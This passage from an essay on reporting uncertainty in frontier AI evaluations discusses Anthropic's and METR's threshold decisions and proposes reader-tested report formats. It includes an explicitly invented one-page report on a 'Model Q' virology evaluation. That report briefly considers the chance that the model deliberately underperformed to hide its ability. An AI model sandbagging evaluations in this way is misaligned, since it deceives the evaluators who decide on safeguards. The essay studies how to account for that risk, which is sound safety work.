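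Acting on expected progress is sensible because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice one in time. But outsiders can't check the expectation. Zinner found that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR's list of evidence it could not share includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic could have published something like "we expect a speed-up of 2.3 by March, with an 80% range of 1.7 to 3.1". This would probably reveal little about its methods, and readers could check it in March.

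The vagueness could have practical effects. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross this same threshold. It is unclear whether the requirement already applies when the decision is based on future models.

A rule fixed in advance would have made the width of the range less important. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95% interval, it implies roughly a 40% chance that the speed-up was above two, even though the best estimate is below two. If failing to prepare when necessary is ten times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, the break-even point is a 9% chance, far lower than 40%. The threshold has other conditions, such as the role of automation, but a developer using this rule would have had good reason to start preparing without knowing whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

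### A one-page report

The following page reports the invented result from the threshold example. The retests and other details are invented too.

> Model Q is probably below our threshold for help with failed virology experiments, but there is about a 29% chance that a determined user could get it above. We add safeguards when this chance is over 9%, because we think wrongly clearing a model is ten times as bad as adding needless safeguards, so we are adding them before release. The model answered 16 of 40 questions correctly (40%), with a 90% range of 28% to 53% that covers only the luck of which questions we asked. Better prompts and tools usually raise scores by about 5 points, and allowing for this gives 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 60%. We set the threshold at 50% before the test. Neither range covers two things we don't know: how much a good score on written questions helps a novice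 in a laboratory, and whether the model deliberately underperformed. If new tools add 15 points, the largest gain we have seen, the chance of being over the threshold is about 75%. We found no sign that the model is underperforming and is really well over the threshold, and we judge the chance of this to be 5%. Including it would raise our 29% to about 33%. If the score is right but novices can't use the advice in practice, the safeguards are unnecessary. We will remove them if the model scores 36% or less on a new 200-question test. We will treat the threshold as crossed if it scores 50% or more, or if a laboratory trial shows that it doubles novices' success. This result expires in six months. When we retested all eight of our earlier models after six months, using newer tools, scores rose by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and one model ended above its published range.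 We have not published the questions or our prompts, but a government AI institute has seen both and considers the 5-point allowance reasonable.

Some parts of this page have much better support than others.

| Part of the page | Evidence for including it | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding with a probability | Readers understood the IPCC's likelihood terms better with numbers beside them | Putting the decision first, and the cost ratio |
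| Numerical range | In experiments, ranges reduced trust much less than vague caveats did | Choosing 90% instead of 80% or 95% |
| What the range leaves out | METR's printed intervals left out several large sources of error | Which omissions to list, and whether readers notice them |
| Scenarios | The Bank of England's adverse scenario in July 2026 showed what higher energy prices would do, which its fan chart could not | Which scenarios to choose, and the 5% |
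| What would change the decision | No reader experiments | Nearly all of it |
| Past errors | The Bank's record showed when its ranges were too wide or too narrow | How many retests are enough |

The section on what would change the decision has the least evidence behind it, but it is worth including because STREAM asks for the same information and a developer that has published its conditions will find it harder to change them later. The expiry date follows the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion that results should be valid for a limited time.

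Reporting past errors is the most useful practice to borrow from central banks, but eight retests are too few to establish calibration. Even if each model had only a 5% chance of ending above its range, at least one of the eight would do so about a third of the time. The evaluator must also retest every model, or say which ones it left out, because a developer could make its record look better by retesting only the models it expects to do well. A new evaluator should say that it has no record yet.

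People who want to release the model should not write the page. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the teams that assess models from the teams that develop them. Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company, and it promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version. The same conditions would suit the institute that vouches for the material withheld from this page.

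### Testing the page on readers

An evaluator should find out whether people can use the page before relying on it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose checking whether a decision-maker can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also want decision-makers to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. They devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. For the page about Model Q, the questions could be:

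1. Explain: Why add safeguards to a model that scored below the threshold?
2. Reason: What should the developer do if the chance of being over the threshold is 5%?
3. Predict: Would asking five times as many questions remove most of the uncertainty?
4. Challenge: Which number on the page has the weakest support?
5. Revise: What should happen if the model scores 52% on the new test?

A good first answer would mention the 29% chance and the consequences of a mistake. A good second answer would be "no safeguards", and a good third would be "no, because better tools could still raise the score". The weakest estimate is probably the 5% chance of hidden ability. A score of 52% means the threshold has been crossed.

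Testing the wording on ten real decision-makers would be enough to find the common misreadings. If a third of decision-makers would misunderstand a sentence in the same way, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten will. Barrett and colleagues worry that pressure to move quickly reduces scrutiny, so the testers should give participants about as much time as they would have before a real release.

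Comparing versions takes more people. Researchers could randomly assign each participant to see the full page, the score with its error bar, or the score with a vague caveat. If half of the people who see just the score and error bar answer a question correctly, about 170 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 65% with another version.

Good decisions matter more than correct answers, so participants should also decide whether to add safeguards to a series of invented models. The researchers would know each model's true ability and penalize participants ten times as heavily for wrongly clearing a model as for adding needless safeguards. Participants would learn the outcome after each decision, so they could discover how far to trust the ranges. The best version of the page is the one that leads to the lowest total penalty.

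The same experiment could test whether the page limits the strategic use of uncertainty. Researchers could pay half the participants a bonus for every model they release without safeguards. With a vague report, these participants would probably release many more models than the others. A good page should narrow that gap. If this one doesn't, the developer should leave the decision to people who have no stake in the release.
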